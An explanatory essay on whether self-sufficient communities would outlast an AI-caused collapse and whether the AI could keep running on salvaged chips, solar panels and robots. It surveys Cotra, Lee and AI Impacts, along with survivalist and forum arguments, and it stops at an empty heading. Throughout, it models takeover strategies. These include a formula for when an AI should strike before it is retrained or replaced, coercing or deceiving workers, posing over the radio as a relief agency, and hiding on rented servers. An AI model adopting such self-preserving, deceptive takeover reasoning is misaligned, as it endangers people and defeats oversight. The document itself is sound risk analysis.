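# Would small self-sufficient communities survive a collapse caused by AI, and would the collapse limit the AI?

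## What is being asked, and what an AI runs on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs. The most capable of them run on specialised chips in data centres, which are large buildings that need a steady supply of electricity, cooling and spare parts. Data centres in turn depend on power stations, mines, chip factories and the people who keep them working. Some people fear that AI could cause a collapse, meaning a lasting loss of trade, power grids, government and industrial supply over most of the world. Others take comfort in the argument that an AI that brought society down would cut off its own electricity, and that remote communities able to feed themselves would survive. The usual reply is that a capable system could keep running on what remained, or rebuild from it, and that the survivors would then live at its mercy.

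A self-sufficient community is a group that can feed, house and reproduce itself for generations without goods from outside. A family with solar panels and three years of dried food does not qualify, because the food runs out and the panels wear out.

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three questions. Would the community survive the collapse itself, with its hunger, disease and missing medicines? Would the AI keep working afterwards? If it did, would the community survive that too? These questions can have different answers. A valley of farmers might get through the famine and then lose its river to a data centre that needed cooling water. Or it might run out of seed and starve in the second winter, even if every data centre on earth had shut down.

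### Who raises the question

On internet forums about AI risk, people have asked how an "AI prepper" would compare with someone who prepares for nuclear war. (A prepper stores supplies and learns skills to prepare for a disaster.) Most replies were discouraging, though a few people thought remote camps might escape notice.

Survivalists have been less hesitant. In SurvivalBlog's *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI*, the site's founder, who signs as JWR, sets out a worst case in twelve daily steps, though he says it might take minutes or years. An AI escapes from its laboratory, copies itself across the world's servers, takes over surveillance, bribes and blackmails leaders, attacks the infrastructure of countries that resist, and finally declares world peace. He writes that the worst place to be is a big-city apartment full of internet connections, and the best is an off-grid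 farm or ranch with gravity-fed spring water. He told readers that the spring and summer of 2026 might be their last chance to move, but both seasons have passed without the takeover he feared.

In JWR's worst case, the countries that comply prosper rather than collapse, so the farm protects its owner from surveillance and pressure at least as much as from hunger. Elsewhere he treats collapse as the remedy. In SurvivalBlog's *AI* he writes that only a total, worldwide failure of the power grids could stop an AI that had spread across networks, and he doubts that the public would accept one. In another SurvivalBlog essay he proposes that people deliberately cut the grids and the internet if AIs get out of control, which would cause an economic depression that might last five or six decades.

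In Natural News' *How to Survive the AI Human Extermination Agenda* (2026), the AI itself turns off the grid, halts the fuel refineries and stops food deliveries, then waits while most people die. Rural homesteaders with solar panels, private wells, gardens and repair skills survive. The essay deserves little weight as evidence because it blames a "globalist" plot, cites mostly the site's own articles and sends readers to a shop under the author's pen name. It also doesn't address the point in dispute, what the AI would run on after turning off the grid.

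By late 2026 milder versions of the worry had reached the general public. After a series of outages in November disrupted American flights, banks and email, *Doomsday Readiness* (Skinner, 2026) reported no evidence of a link between them and repeated the US emergency agency's standing advice to keep three days of supplies. *AI 'prepping' for the medium term* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) mentioned British advice to open a second bank account and a New York Times journalist's plan for getting his family through a week without infrastructure. These preparations are all for an interruption, and assume that someone is restoring the supply.

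Ventures such as Fortitude Ranch fall between the three-day kit and the self-sufficient community. The Week's *Ready for the apocalypse* describes Fortitude Ranch as eight American compounds with more than 1,000 paying members, solar panels, farm animals and stocks of food and medicine. The article also relays a sceptic's example of a lone prepper who breaks a leg, gets gangrene and dies within a month. That seems a fair reason to ask about communities rather than households.

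### Three ways to a collapse

Whether any of this advice is sound depends on what caused the collapse. One possible cause is an accident with a narrow system, one that does a single job. For example, grid operators on several continents could adopt the same program to balance supply and demand, and a fault in it might wreck equipment that takes years to replace. The program has no plans for people and stops when its computers stop, so it would not seek out survivors. They would still face the old problem of living without industry.

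People might instead use an AI as a weapon, say to design a contagious pathogen. Distance then protects a community until someone carries the disease in, and whether the AI keeps running hardly matters. The danger that outlasts the attack comes from the attackers, who are human and need to eat. This threat also calls for different preparations. *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) recounts in Chinese how an AI researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area, under the pseudonym Henry, told Business Insider he would build a shelter against a pathogen that an AI had made or helped to make. His design is a positive-pressure grow tent with a stack of high-grade air filters over the inlet and three years of food inside, for perhaps less than $10,000. It might well keep out a virus, but if farming supplies were lost permanently, the food would still run out after three years.

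The remaining possibility is a misaligned general AI acting for itself. General AI means a system that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people, or better. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes such a system as starting out with a worker's mental abilities but no human body. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. If such a system had a goal that would take decades of computing, blacking out the continent tomorrow would end the work, so it would have reason to keep the grid running and people at their jobs until it could do without both. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Self-sufficient AI* that, in the extreme case, AIs would have to be able to manage without people before they killed the last of them, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us."

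The comforting argument works best for an accidental collapse, where the AI was never going to pursue anyone, and worst for the kind of AI that people fear most. An AI with the foresight to plan a collapse would probably wait until it could survive one. But it might misjudge its own needs, or people might cut the power to stop it, as JWR proposes, before it is ready.

### What an AI runs on

An AI needs electricity first. A chip turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat, so a data centre also needs fans, pumps and often water to carry the heat away. If the cooling fails, the chips overheat and shut down. Cables connect the chips to one another and the data centre to the outside world. An AI that lost its outside links could keep computing, but it could not observe or control anything beyond its own site.

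Networks also have weaknesses. In *From power generators to CB radios*, Coffey interviews the man behind the website Start Prepping UK, who points out that somebody can cut the cables and that the internet goes down when the power does. He adds that any one point of failure would take down the whole internet, which is too strong, because networks can usually route traffic around a single broken cable. They are much less likely to be able to route it around a continent without electricity.

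AI also depends on repair. Fans, disks, power supplies and chips fail routinely in a building with thousands of machines, and technicians replace them. Cotra compares this work to what a living body does constantly to hold off decay. The power lines and the building itself need the same upkeep.

The trained AI system itself needs much less upkeep. It is essentially a very large file of numbers, and copies can sit on a disk with the power off. A blackout therefore stops an AI without destroying it. A person or machine would have to find working chips and electricity to start it again.

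Over years, an AI's list of needs grows. Gas, coal and nuclear power stations need fuel, and so do the diesel generators that many data centres keep for emergencies. Solar panels and wind turbines need no fuel, but their electronics and moving parts wear out. Transformers, pumps and bearings eventually need replacing too, and each comes from a factory with its own suppliers. Chips are the hardest item to supply. Cotra describes a chain that starts at specialised mines for high-purity quartz and goes on to silicon wafers, which lithography machines turn into chips by printing circuits with light. More chips then require more buildings and power stations. An AI could put off some of this by making its code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but Cotra expects those gains to run out.

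Together, these needs are called infrastructure dependence, and labour is a large part of it. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a conversation between the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Lee stresses how scattered the work is. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Others climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable or move through crawl spaces to connect it. Machines may do 99% of such a job and still need a person nearby for the rest, so the necessary workers could not all live in one place.

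Cotra guesses that sustaining the AI systems now running takes tens of millions of people. She says she does not know the number, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and track how it shrinks. Her figure is for today's AI, with all its copies and customers. A few copies on a few machines would need far fewer people, at least until the machines wore out, and much of the disagreement about collapse is about how many fewer.

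### Self-sufficient AI and robot armies

Cotra calls AI that has escaped this dependence "self-sufficient AI". She means a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It counts as self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, which Lee disputes.

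The definition requires growth as well as survival. An AI that ran for thirty years on a hydroelectric dam and a warehouse of spare parts would not meet it, though the difference might not matter to a village downstream. Meeting the definition also depends on what people have built. An AI that could in principle run power stations through robots is not yet self-sufficient if humans still do the job. Cotra acknowledges that such an AI might find a creative way to survive after the humans died.

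Her thought experiment also removes all the people and leaves the equipment standing, whereas a collapse would leave some people alive and damage much of the equipment. So an AI that passed her test on paper might still fail after a war that destroyed its chip factories, and one that failed the test might keep running with human help. JWR expects AIs to get their "hands" through bribes and blackmail. Cotra and Lee consider a more orderly version, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Cotra raises the possibility that a thousand unskilled people would be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. An AI could get by with a small number of willing or frightened helpers if Cotra is closer to the truth, but it would need something like a functioning country if Lee is.

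There is a similar gap in talk of a "robot army", which can mean either a robot workforce or robot fighters. A robot workforce consists of machines that mine, build, repair and carry. Robot fighters are armed drones and ground machines, steered by people or software. Fighters could decide whether a community survives a hostile AI, but they don't keep that AI running, and they add to its needs because they also use up fuel, batteries and parts. Success with armed drones is weak evidence that an AI could look after its own power supply, since a drone that can destroy an electricity substation in an afternoon cannot rebuild it.

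## The argument that an AI would fall with the society it depends on

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, wrote *A TAI Which Kills All Humans Might Also Doom Itself* in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and gloomiest writers on AI risk. (TAI is transformative AI, which here can be read as general AI or something more capable.) Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI which killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself too.

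Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI has long-term goals.
2. To go on pursuing them, it has to survive.
3. It survives only while it has electricity, spare parts and, every few years, new chips.
4. People run the power grid, make the parts and make the chips, and much of what they know exists only in their heads.
5. Killing those people would therefore destroy what keeps the AI running, unless it had already made sure that it could do their work.

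So an AI that killed everyone without first making sure it could survive without them would endanger its own goals. Early in the essay, AI Impacts calls murdering all humans suicide for the AI, but by the end it claims only that the AI would risk destroying itself. The premises support only the weaker claim, because the AI's untested skills might turn out to be good enough.

The third and fourth premises are hard to dispute as a description of today. AI Impacts puts the working life of graphics chips, which run most AI, at about five to seven years. It describes their supply chain as one of the most complicated ever created, with a few key companies at each step and the steps spread around the world. A collapse could break that chain without killing many of the people in it, because a chip factory that can't import its chemicals has to stop even if all its engineers are alive. In that respect,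 the argument applies to collapse as well as to extinction, but a collapse would leave survivors whom the AI might still put to work.

### Learning the work

One of the four objections AI Impacts considers is that a sufficiently capable AI could work out how to do all these jobs itself. AI Impacts grants that it might, but points out that the AI couldn't be confident of this without trying. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk but not remove it, because jobs like repairing a power station turbine also take knowledge that most people don't have.

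They partly lack tacit knowledge, which is know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee asks what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared while the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific that the textbooks don't cover, such as which settings a certain machine needs to avoid a certain fault.

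Lee's thought experiment leaves billions of other people alive, with working power stations and universities. An AI trying to restart the same factories after a collapse would have much less help. But it might have learned more about the work beforehand than any outsider has, which is the basis of Cotra's first reply. She expects companies to have trained AIs on this tacit knowledge by then, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. They would use reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and adjusts towards whatever succeeded.

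Her second reply is that AIs may become very good at learning unfamiliar things. Such a system could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. A task it had never done before would then slow it down without destroying it.

Lee was not sure about the profits. He supposed that factories had already automated most routine tasks and that the remaining staff largely fixed machines. Replacing them would save their salaries but might not produce chips any faster. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them, can easily supply. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he wondered whether the real obstacle to building them in America was expertise that Taiwanese workers find hard to pass on. If he is right, companies have more reason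 to capture that expertise but will also find it harder to do so.

Cotra's first reply also has to cover more than chip factories. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that many suppliers further up the chain are less rewarding to automate. Cotra guesses that general-purpose robots would take over those jobs, much as general-purpose chatbots took over many kinds of desk work at once. That may be right, but the AI would need the unprofitable suppliers as well as the lucrative ones, because a chain of thousands of products can stop if one is missing.

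The second reply depends on how far intelligence can make up for a lack of experience. Lee argues in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, an Understanding AI review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, however intelligent. Even a very intelligent agent eventually has to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. His main examples are living things, wars and elections. A chip factory is far more orderly than an election, and people designed every machine in it, so an AI would probably find it easier to predict. But experiments use up wafers, chemicals and machine parts, and after a collapse the AI could not order more.

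AI Impacts' answer to this objection holds for an AI that wants to be nearly certain it will survive. It is less convincing for an AI that would accept a fair chance of surviving, or one whose makers had already taught it most of the work.

### Testing the skills and coercing the workers

An AI with untested skills could test them before killing anyone, but AI Impacts argues that people would notice. They may find it very hard to tell whether an AI is deceiving them about its aims, but they could much more easily see it making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid. Lee's review gives this some further support. He expects rival companies to match any leading AI within months, so people suspicious of one system could ask another for advice.

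This answer assumes that the AI has to practise in secret. AI Impacts does imagine people asking an AI to show that it can recreate itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves), but calls that an obviously dangerous request. Businesses could give AIs similar practice through requests that look harmless. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI companies, chip factories and the firms that equip them will race to automate their own work as soon as AIs can do it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. One firm might have an AI drive the trucks at a mine, and another might have one run the night shift at a chip factory. Each would be testing an AI's skills openly, and none would have asked for an AI that could manage without people. AI Impacts' answer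 is sound for now, but it will get weaker if automation goes as Cotra expects.

AI Impacts accepts that an AI might also enslave skilled workers, or persuade them to work for it, until it had learned to do the work itself. This would be much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing, because the AI would need all the relevant workers, who live in many countries and may have very different loyalties.

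How well this answer holds depends on the number of workers needed. It looks strong if Cotra's guess of tens of millions is about right for today. But in her conversation with Lee, Cotra adds that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could make the difference in an AI takeover.

An AI that needs millions of workers may not have to persuade them of anything. Whatever a quartz miner thinks of AI, he supplies the chip industry today because the job pays, and he might not notice if the money started coming from somewhere else. Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

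But wages only motivate people if there is something to buy. A miner needs food, and delivering it takes trucks, fuel and roads. An AI that relied on paid or coerced labour would therefore have a strong reason to prevent a collapse, or at least to keep part of the world out of it. Coercion is a good answer to the claim that an AI needs robots before it can seize power, but it would be much less useful to an AI that wants to bring society down.

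### An AI that does not need to survive

The last of the four objections is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that its argument is aimed at people who already assume the AI has long-term goals, and that such an AI would need to survive to pursue them. If the AI has no long-term goals, the argument no longer applies, but there is also less reason to expect the AI to kill everyone. That expectation usually rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals all give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A system with only short-term goals has little use for the world's resources.

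This is a fair reply to Yudkowsky's picture, but it assumes that an AI with long-term goals needs to survive to achieve them, which isn't always true. Suppose an AI's goal was to keep a certain factory from ever reopening. Destroying the factory and the society that could rebuild it might achieve this permanently, with no further work from the AI. Other goals might need continued work, but a successor could do it. The second premise is plausible for a goal like running as many calculations as possible, but much less plausible for a goal that a single act of destruction could achieve.

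AI Impacts also concedes that intelligent beings sometimes kill themselves along with others. It considers murder-suicide by an AI a problem worth considering, though perhaps a smaller one than killing for power. It doesn't estimate how likely either is.

### How much has to be in place first

The sharpest criticism of the essay came in a reader's comment on the AI Impacts site. The reader agreed that an AI seeking power would need the Earth to stay habitable for people for "more than zero days", and found the question of how many days interesting. But the reader wrote that the essay could not help answer it, because it showed no effort to think from the AI's perspective. The reader argued that anyone who imagined facing these problems and wanting to solve them would have noticed obvious ways to reduce them.

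The reader suggested starting with a person who has the kind of influence that people might soon give to an AI, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company. That person could probably do quite a lot to help an AI keep running without humans. They could approve a large stock of spare chips, put the next data centre beside a hydroelectric dam, invest in a company that makes repair robots, or pay engineers to record how they do their jobs. These are all ordinary business decisions, so nobody would suspect a plot.

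The companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a related complaint. Its page *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* says that people tend to start from a pleasant outcome, such as a world in which AIs keep humans around, and then invent reasons why an AI would want it. The page cites chess, where a person working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. This is a good warning against assuming that people will always be useful, but chess involves no physical work such as maintaining power lines. AI Impacts' argument requires only that people be useful until machines can do their work, and the chess example doesn't show when that will be.

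On an internet forum about AI risk, one participant argued that an AI which understood its situation and wanted to survive could not safely destroy mankind until it had enough robot workers. These would have to replace data centre technicians, power station staff, chip makers, miners, truckers, mechanics and road crews. On this view, an AI catastrophe could not happen before the economy was fully automated, and such an economy might never be worth building. He thought the AI would more likely open a cryptocurrency wallet, earn money from remote work or fraud, and run quietly on rented servers. It would then want human society to continue because it would be buying services from it.

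Another participant replied that this argument overstated what the AI would need. It would not need chip factories on the day it struck, only confidence that it could build them later. In the meantime it could use stockpiles and take energy and materials that people had been using. Even refuelling the power stations could wait, possibly for a long time, if only the data centres were still drawing electricity.

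The reply is right about the order in which an AI needs things. A society's stores would last much longer if they supported only a few computers. If a coal-fired station could run at a tenth of its usual output, a month's coal might last most of a year. But many large stations can't run steadily at such low output, gas-fired ones usually depend on a pipeline rather than stored fuel, and something would have to disconnect the towns without shutting down the whole grid. The AI could also make its chips last longer by running only some of them at a time. Stockpiles would give it time to learn, but it would still have to master chip-making before the last chips failed. If Lee is right that restarting the industry could take decades, the AI might well run out of chips first.

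The same participant also explained why an AI might not want to wait until it was ready. People might shut it down, or they might launch a different misaligned AI. Its developers might also retrain it so that its goals changed, or drop it for a newer model. The choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let *a* be the chance that the AI succeeds against humanity and keeps running if it acts now, and *b* the chance if it prepares first. Let *c* be the chance that something stops or alters it while it prepares. Waiting is the better choice if

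(1 − *c*) × *b* > *a*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI would have a 90% chance of success if it prepared first and a 10% chance if it acted now. It would do better to wait unless the risk of being replaced or stopped while it prepared was above about 89%. If stockpiles and earlier automation raised its chance of success now to 50%, it would do better to act now if that risk was above about 44%. An AI that expects to be replaced soon may therefore act well before it is self-sufficient.

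The first participant thought the AI would risk little by waiting, because it could spread copies of itself over many hidden, rented servers, making a shutdown very unlikely. His opponent answered that a second misaligned AI would probably seize every computer and halt its rivals, so hiding from people would not be enough. The first participant conceded that an AI that took computers by force might plausibly kill everyone to avoid being shut down. He still expected a cautious AI to pay for what it needed, partly because the world already has billions of people it could hire for physical work such as repairing power lines.

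Neither of them gave figures for how long the stores would last or how likely a shutdown was, so the exchange doesn't settle when an AI would strike. It does show that an AI could strike before it was fully self-sufficient, if it had enough power, chips and machines to keep going until it had built the rest.

### A reason to wait

The argument is most useful as a prediction that a far-sighted AI would wait before attacking, and some writers who fear AI would agree with that prediction. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes over a country, builds robotic infrastructure there and only then releases biological weapons. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, describes an AI that spends years or decades gathering resources, knowledge and influence before doing anything openly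 hostile.

It is uncertain how long AI would take to become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, while Lee's median guess is fifty. Cotra suggests that an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could look for signs of this. She adds that they should not put off safety measures until a self-sufficient AI obviously exists.

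An AI with a reason to wait could still act, because a system that can shut down a power grid can do so whether or not it will survive the consequences. It might misjudge how long its fuel would last, or be good at breaking into computers but bad at planning. One reader of the AI Impacts essay imagined an AI playing the part of a villain, which captures enough computers and power stations to cause a disaster without thinking about what comes next. When it later needs a repair, it tries to contact the people who could help, but none are left.

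In that case the AI would eventually fail, though too late to save most of its victims. A remote community that could feed itself through the years after the collapse might outlast the AI without having to confront it.

The argument offers even less protection against people who use AI to do harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing, which could be a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. Dependence on human labour gives a reason for restraint only where an AI is choosing for itself and wants to survive. A government that uses an AI to attack a rival's power grid may not mind losing the AI afterwards.

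## The reply that a small surviving system could rebuild

An AI that brought society down before it was self-sufficient would have to rely on the equipment and supplies it already had until it could make everything else it needed. The starting set is the smallest collection of chips, power sources and robots that would let it do this without people. Nobody has measured how big that set would be, and guesses range from the contents of a single house to most of a modern economy.

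### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) revisits the old fear that a small team could build an AI that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. In an online discussion of the essay, a critic objected that even a brilliant AI would depend on long human supply chains. A defender of the scenario replied with a thought experiment.

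Suppose that every human on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots search the neighbourhood for equipment, and each extra chip and panel they bring back lets the AI run another copy of itself. They also build more robots from scrap and repair one another. The defender asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

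He expected the panels to work for 30 years. Many home solar systems shut off when the grid does, but he believed a resourceful electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already on the panels. If so, an AI with hands could too. That seems right, although one panel would not be enough. A typical panel produces about 400 watts in full sun and perhaps 70 watts averaged over days and nights, while a powerful graphics chip draws 300 watts or more. The AI would need four or five panels to run each chip continuously. With only one panel per chip, it would have to be off about three-quarters of the time.

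Chips would be easy to find at first. The defender exaggerated in supposing that every house on the street has a decent one, but he also expected hundreds of millions more in data centres. He mentioned reports of graphics chips lasting for decades, and he thought the AI would keep its chips free of dust and well below their rated temperature. AI Impacts gives a much shorter lifespan of five to seven years, though a data centre probably works its chips much harder than a careful owner would.

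For the robots, he pointed to machines that students had built for about $20,000. They have no fingers, but they can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person steers them. This is evidence that crude arms can do useful work under intelligent control, but much weaker evidence that they could rebuild a gearbox. He added that competent engineers can make impressive mechanical hands from widely available parts, so the first robots might be able to build better hands for later ones.

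Scavenging only postpones the AI's hardest job, which is making chips. The defender granted that this would take a long while, but he thought today's chip industry was a poor guide to the difficulty because companies have designed it to make chips cheaply rather than simply. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light to project a whole pattern onto the silicon from a master copy, which requires extremely precise optics. An electron-beam machine instead draws the pattern with a fine beam, one small spot at a time. It can draw finer details and, in his view, is vastly easier to build, but it is far too slow for companies to use in mass production. An AI with no competitors could accept slow production and run millions of these machines in square kilometres of warehouses.

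This would simplify only one step. The AI would still need purified silicon, chemicals, vacuum pumps and equipment to deposit and etch each layer of the chip, and electron-beam machines themselves contain electronics. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* notes that it would also need machine tools, roads and bridges. *One does not simply replace the humans* stresses how long it would take to bring every stage under one AI's control. A solitary AI could perhaps make cruder chips, as factories did decades ago, but it would need many more of them to do the same amount of thinking.

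### The critic's case and his concession

The critic had expected grids to collapse within days, because power generation needs constant maintenance, and the AI to have no electricity after two weeks at most. He thought robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry, and that the AI could not grow once trade ended. Unless AIs had already automated the economy, he thought they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because easily reached resources would be scarcer and the AIs would have very little computing power.

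He gave no calculation for the 300 to 3,000 years. He linked to two Reddit comments for the power failures, one from a forum about surviving zombies. The claim about grids doesn't need much support, since few people would expect a grid to run for long with nobody operating it. The claim that chips and robots would fail within months is more doubtful, because a chip doesn't stop working when the factory that made it closes.

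The defender answered that he had included a solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. The critic replied that he had not realised the AI would run on solar power alone. He conceded that, on that assumption, it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though "painfully and slowly".

The AI would have to learn to make new parts before its stock of old ones ran out. If panels last about 30 years in use and the AI took 300 years to learn to make new ones, it would need ten generations of panels from old stock. It would also need old chips. A participant in a related discussion thought these would run short well before panels, because there are many kinds of solar cell and some are probably much simpler to make than a chip. An AI that needed even the shortest time in the critic's range would probably fail, so his concession matters most if rebuilding would actually take decades.

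The critic also argued that even if the AI could eventually win, it mattered a lot whether people had one to four weeks, one to twelve months, or one to ten years. With more time, people could use AI systems to work out how to make AI safe. An AI that couldn't survive outside its data centre would also have less reason to escape, so its developers could concentrate on watching it there. He thought the hard part of a takeover was automating enough of the economy that humans stop mattering, and that killing them was easier. Even if some technology could remove the need for long supply chains, he expected developing it to take at least a year of real-world experiments.

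These points concern the time before a collapse, but slow rebuilding would also help any survivors afterward. A remote community might live for a generation or more without meeting a machine if the AI spent those years collecting solar panels in distant suburbs.

### What the thought experiment takes for granted

The dispute is over four assumptions: that human-level AI can run on about one chip, that robots are dexterous enough to repair each other, that there is plenty of usable scrap, and that no hostile survivors interfere.

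The defender assumed that each human equivalent would need at most one chip. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will need something like a single gaming graphics chip rather than a data centre. Today's most capable systems need much more. In the related discussion, one participant thought the chips from a self-driving car would be about enough to run a robot. Another disagreed with people who believe that every robot would need 10,000 high-quality chips to steer it. At 300 watts each, 10,000 chips would draw three megawatts, which is the average output of more than 40,000 solar panels. The hundreds of millions of chips in the defender's story would then run only tens of thousands of robots. An AI might still rebuild under those conditions, but the solar panels on one rooftop would not supply enough power for it to start.

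Dexterity matters because being able to make most repairs is rarely enough. A household robot that does 95% of the chores is useful, but if robots can fix only 95% of one another's faults, the remaining faults build up until most of the robots have one. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines, say with bigger knobs. After a collapse, the robots would have to do the redesigning themselves, starting with equipment made for human fingers.

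How much scrap is usable would depend on what caused the collapse. A pandemic would leave most chips, motors and panels where they were, whereas a nuclear war would destroy many of them. A participant in the related discussion made this point using the film *Terminator 3*, in which the AI, Skynet, starts a nuclear war when it has only a few drones. The war would wreck most of the world's chip production and with it Skynet's ability to build robots. Scrap also decays at different rates. A motor in a dry garage may be fine after 20 years, but an ordinary car battery is often ruined after months without charge.

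The thought experiment makes no allowance for hostile survivors because it begins by assuming that everyone is dead. In a real collapse, people would be looking for the same panels, batteries and tools, and someone with a hammer could destroy the single chip in a minute. A defender would presumably answer that an AI would realistically have many such outposts around the world. Survivors would then have to find every one of them without telephones or vehicles, and probably without knowing that the outposts existed.

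### When the number of robots grows

In the related discussion, one participant imagined a single robot building a second from salvaged car parts, the two building two more, and the four building four more. Another suspected that each copy would be less reliable and less precise than the last, and that the work would wear out the original. Either could be right, depending on how fast the robots in a given population build new ones and how fast they break.

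Let *b* be the number of working robots that each robot builds or restores in a year, and let *L* be the number of years that a robot works before it breaks down. Over its working life, each robot then adds *b* × *L* robots to the population. The population can grow only if

*b* × *L* > 1.

A robot that returns to service after a breakdown counts here as a new one. If *b* and *L* stay constant, the population multiplies by *e* to the power (*b* − 1/*L*) each year, where *e* is about 2.718.

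Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI has 100 robots, each of which builds or restores 1.5 robots a year and works for six months before it breaks down. Each robot then adds only 0.75 robots in its working life, so the population shrinks to about 61 after one year and 8 after five. If better maintenance doubled the working life to a year, each robot would add 1.5, and the population would grow to about 165 after one year and 1,200 after five.

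With the better figures, the population doubles about every 17 months. Going from two robots to a million takes 19 doublings, or roughly 26 years, which is close to the working life of the first solar panels. But two robots might die out first. If breakdowns happen at random, the chance that *n* robots eventually die out is (1/(*b* × *L*)) to the power *n*, which is 44% for two robots and less than 2% for ten. Under the formula, a lone robot can still build others, but in reality it couldn't repair itself, so the risk for two would be higher. A participant in the related discussion said that an AI with only a few ways to act on the world is vulnerable to accidents. Another pointed out that a factory might hold a thousand robots, enough that bad luck would hardly matter.

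If the original robots in the same example have a product of 1.5, and worsening copies lower it by 10% each generation, the fifth generation's product is 0.98 and that generation can no longer replace itself. To prevent this, the AI would have to improve its methods faster than its materials got worse.

A small system might survive frequent breakdowns. Lee remarks that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could manage with robots that failed every week by continually repairing or replacing them. *L*, as used above, would be 1/52, so each robot would have to restore more than 52 others a year. If a repair took one day, a robot could restore seven a week, so it would have time for other work. Spare parts would then be the limit. Chips are the worst case, because the AI can only use up the stock it finds until it can make its own. How long that stock lasts depends on how quickly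 chips fail.

### Working through people

An AI with too few robots could use people to do physical work instead. Cold Takes describes AIs winning allies through manipulation, deception, threats and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would struggle to recognise the AI's headquarters. A fairly small property, possibly underground, could house a very large number of AIs. The AIs would not have to be more intelligent than people for this to work.

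Most of this depends on a working economy in which an AI can pay rent. After a collapse, it could instead trade medical advice, electricity or instructions for repairing a pump for a cartload of solar panels. It could also pose over the radio as a relief agency or a surviving government. Coercion would be harder without armed machines, because people can ignore orders given over a radio, though an AI that controlled a town's water supply might not need weapons. All these methods would be easier than building robots, but with each one some people would learn that a machine was still running.

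The critic and the defender also disagreed about how far persuasion could go. The defender pointed out that Stalin became dictator without superhuman intelligence, although people could in principle have jailed him along the way, and asked why an AI could not do the same. The critic answered that Stalin was willing to wait, already held a powerful post, and made alliances that he later broke. Others, such as Trotsky, had handled the logistics, and the Communists had taken over existing industry. The critic expected a successful AI takeover to look much like this. Stalin's rise suggests that a single ruler can take control of a country's workers, but Stalin never had to create an industrial society out of almost nothing.

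Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how many workers an AI would need. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough if millions of robots did far more than machines do now and people filled the gaps, as in a nearly automatic factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee doesn't find this plausible and keeps to tens of millions, though he isn't sure of the number. He thinks an AI could direct a society through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

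Lee's reasons seem strong for an economy like today's, which needs many kinds of products from scattered places. But both of them are discussing what would sustain a large and lasting population of AIs. A few hundred copies running on salvaged chips would not need the mine in Chile until the salvage ran low. An AI might therefore start with a handful of helpers and need far more people later, when it had to make its own chips. By then it might have built enough robots to do the extra work, or it might find that the survivors were too few and too scattered to do it.

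Cotra's lower figure, if it is right, is only a thousand people, about the population of a large village. Rodriguez, introducing an interview about how AI could take over, mentions superintelligent systems coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones, as a step towards robots that do the work alone. This would still require working phones, a network and people willing to follow the instructions.

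### Starting from human industry

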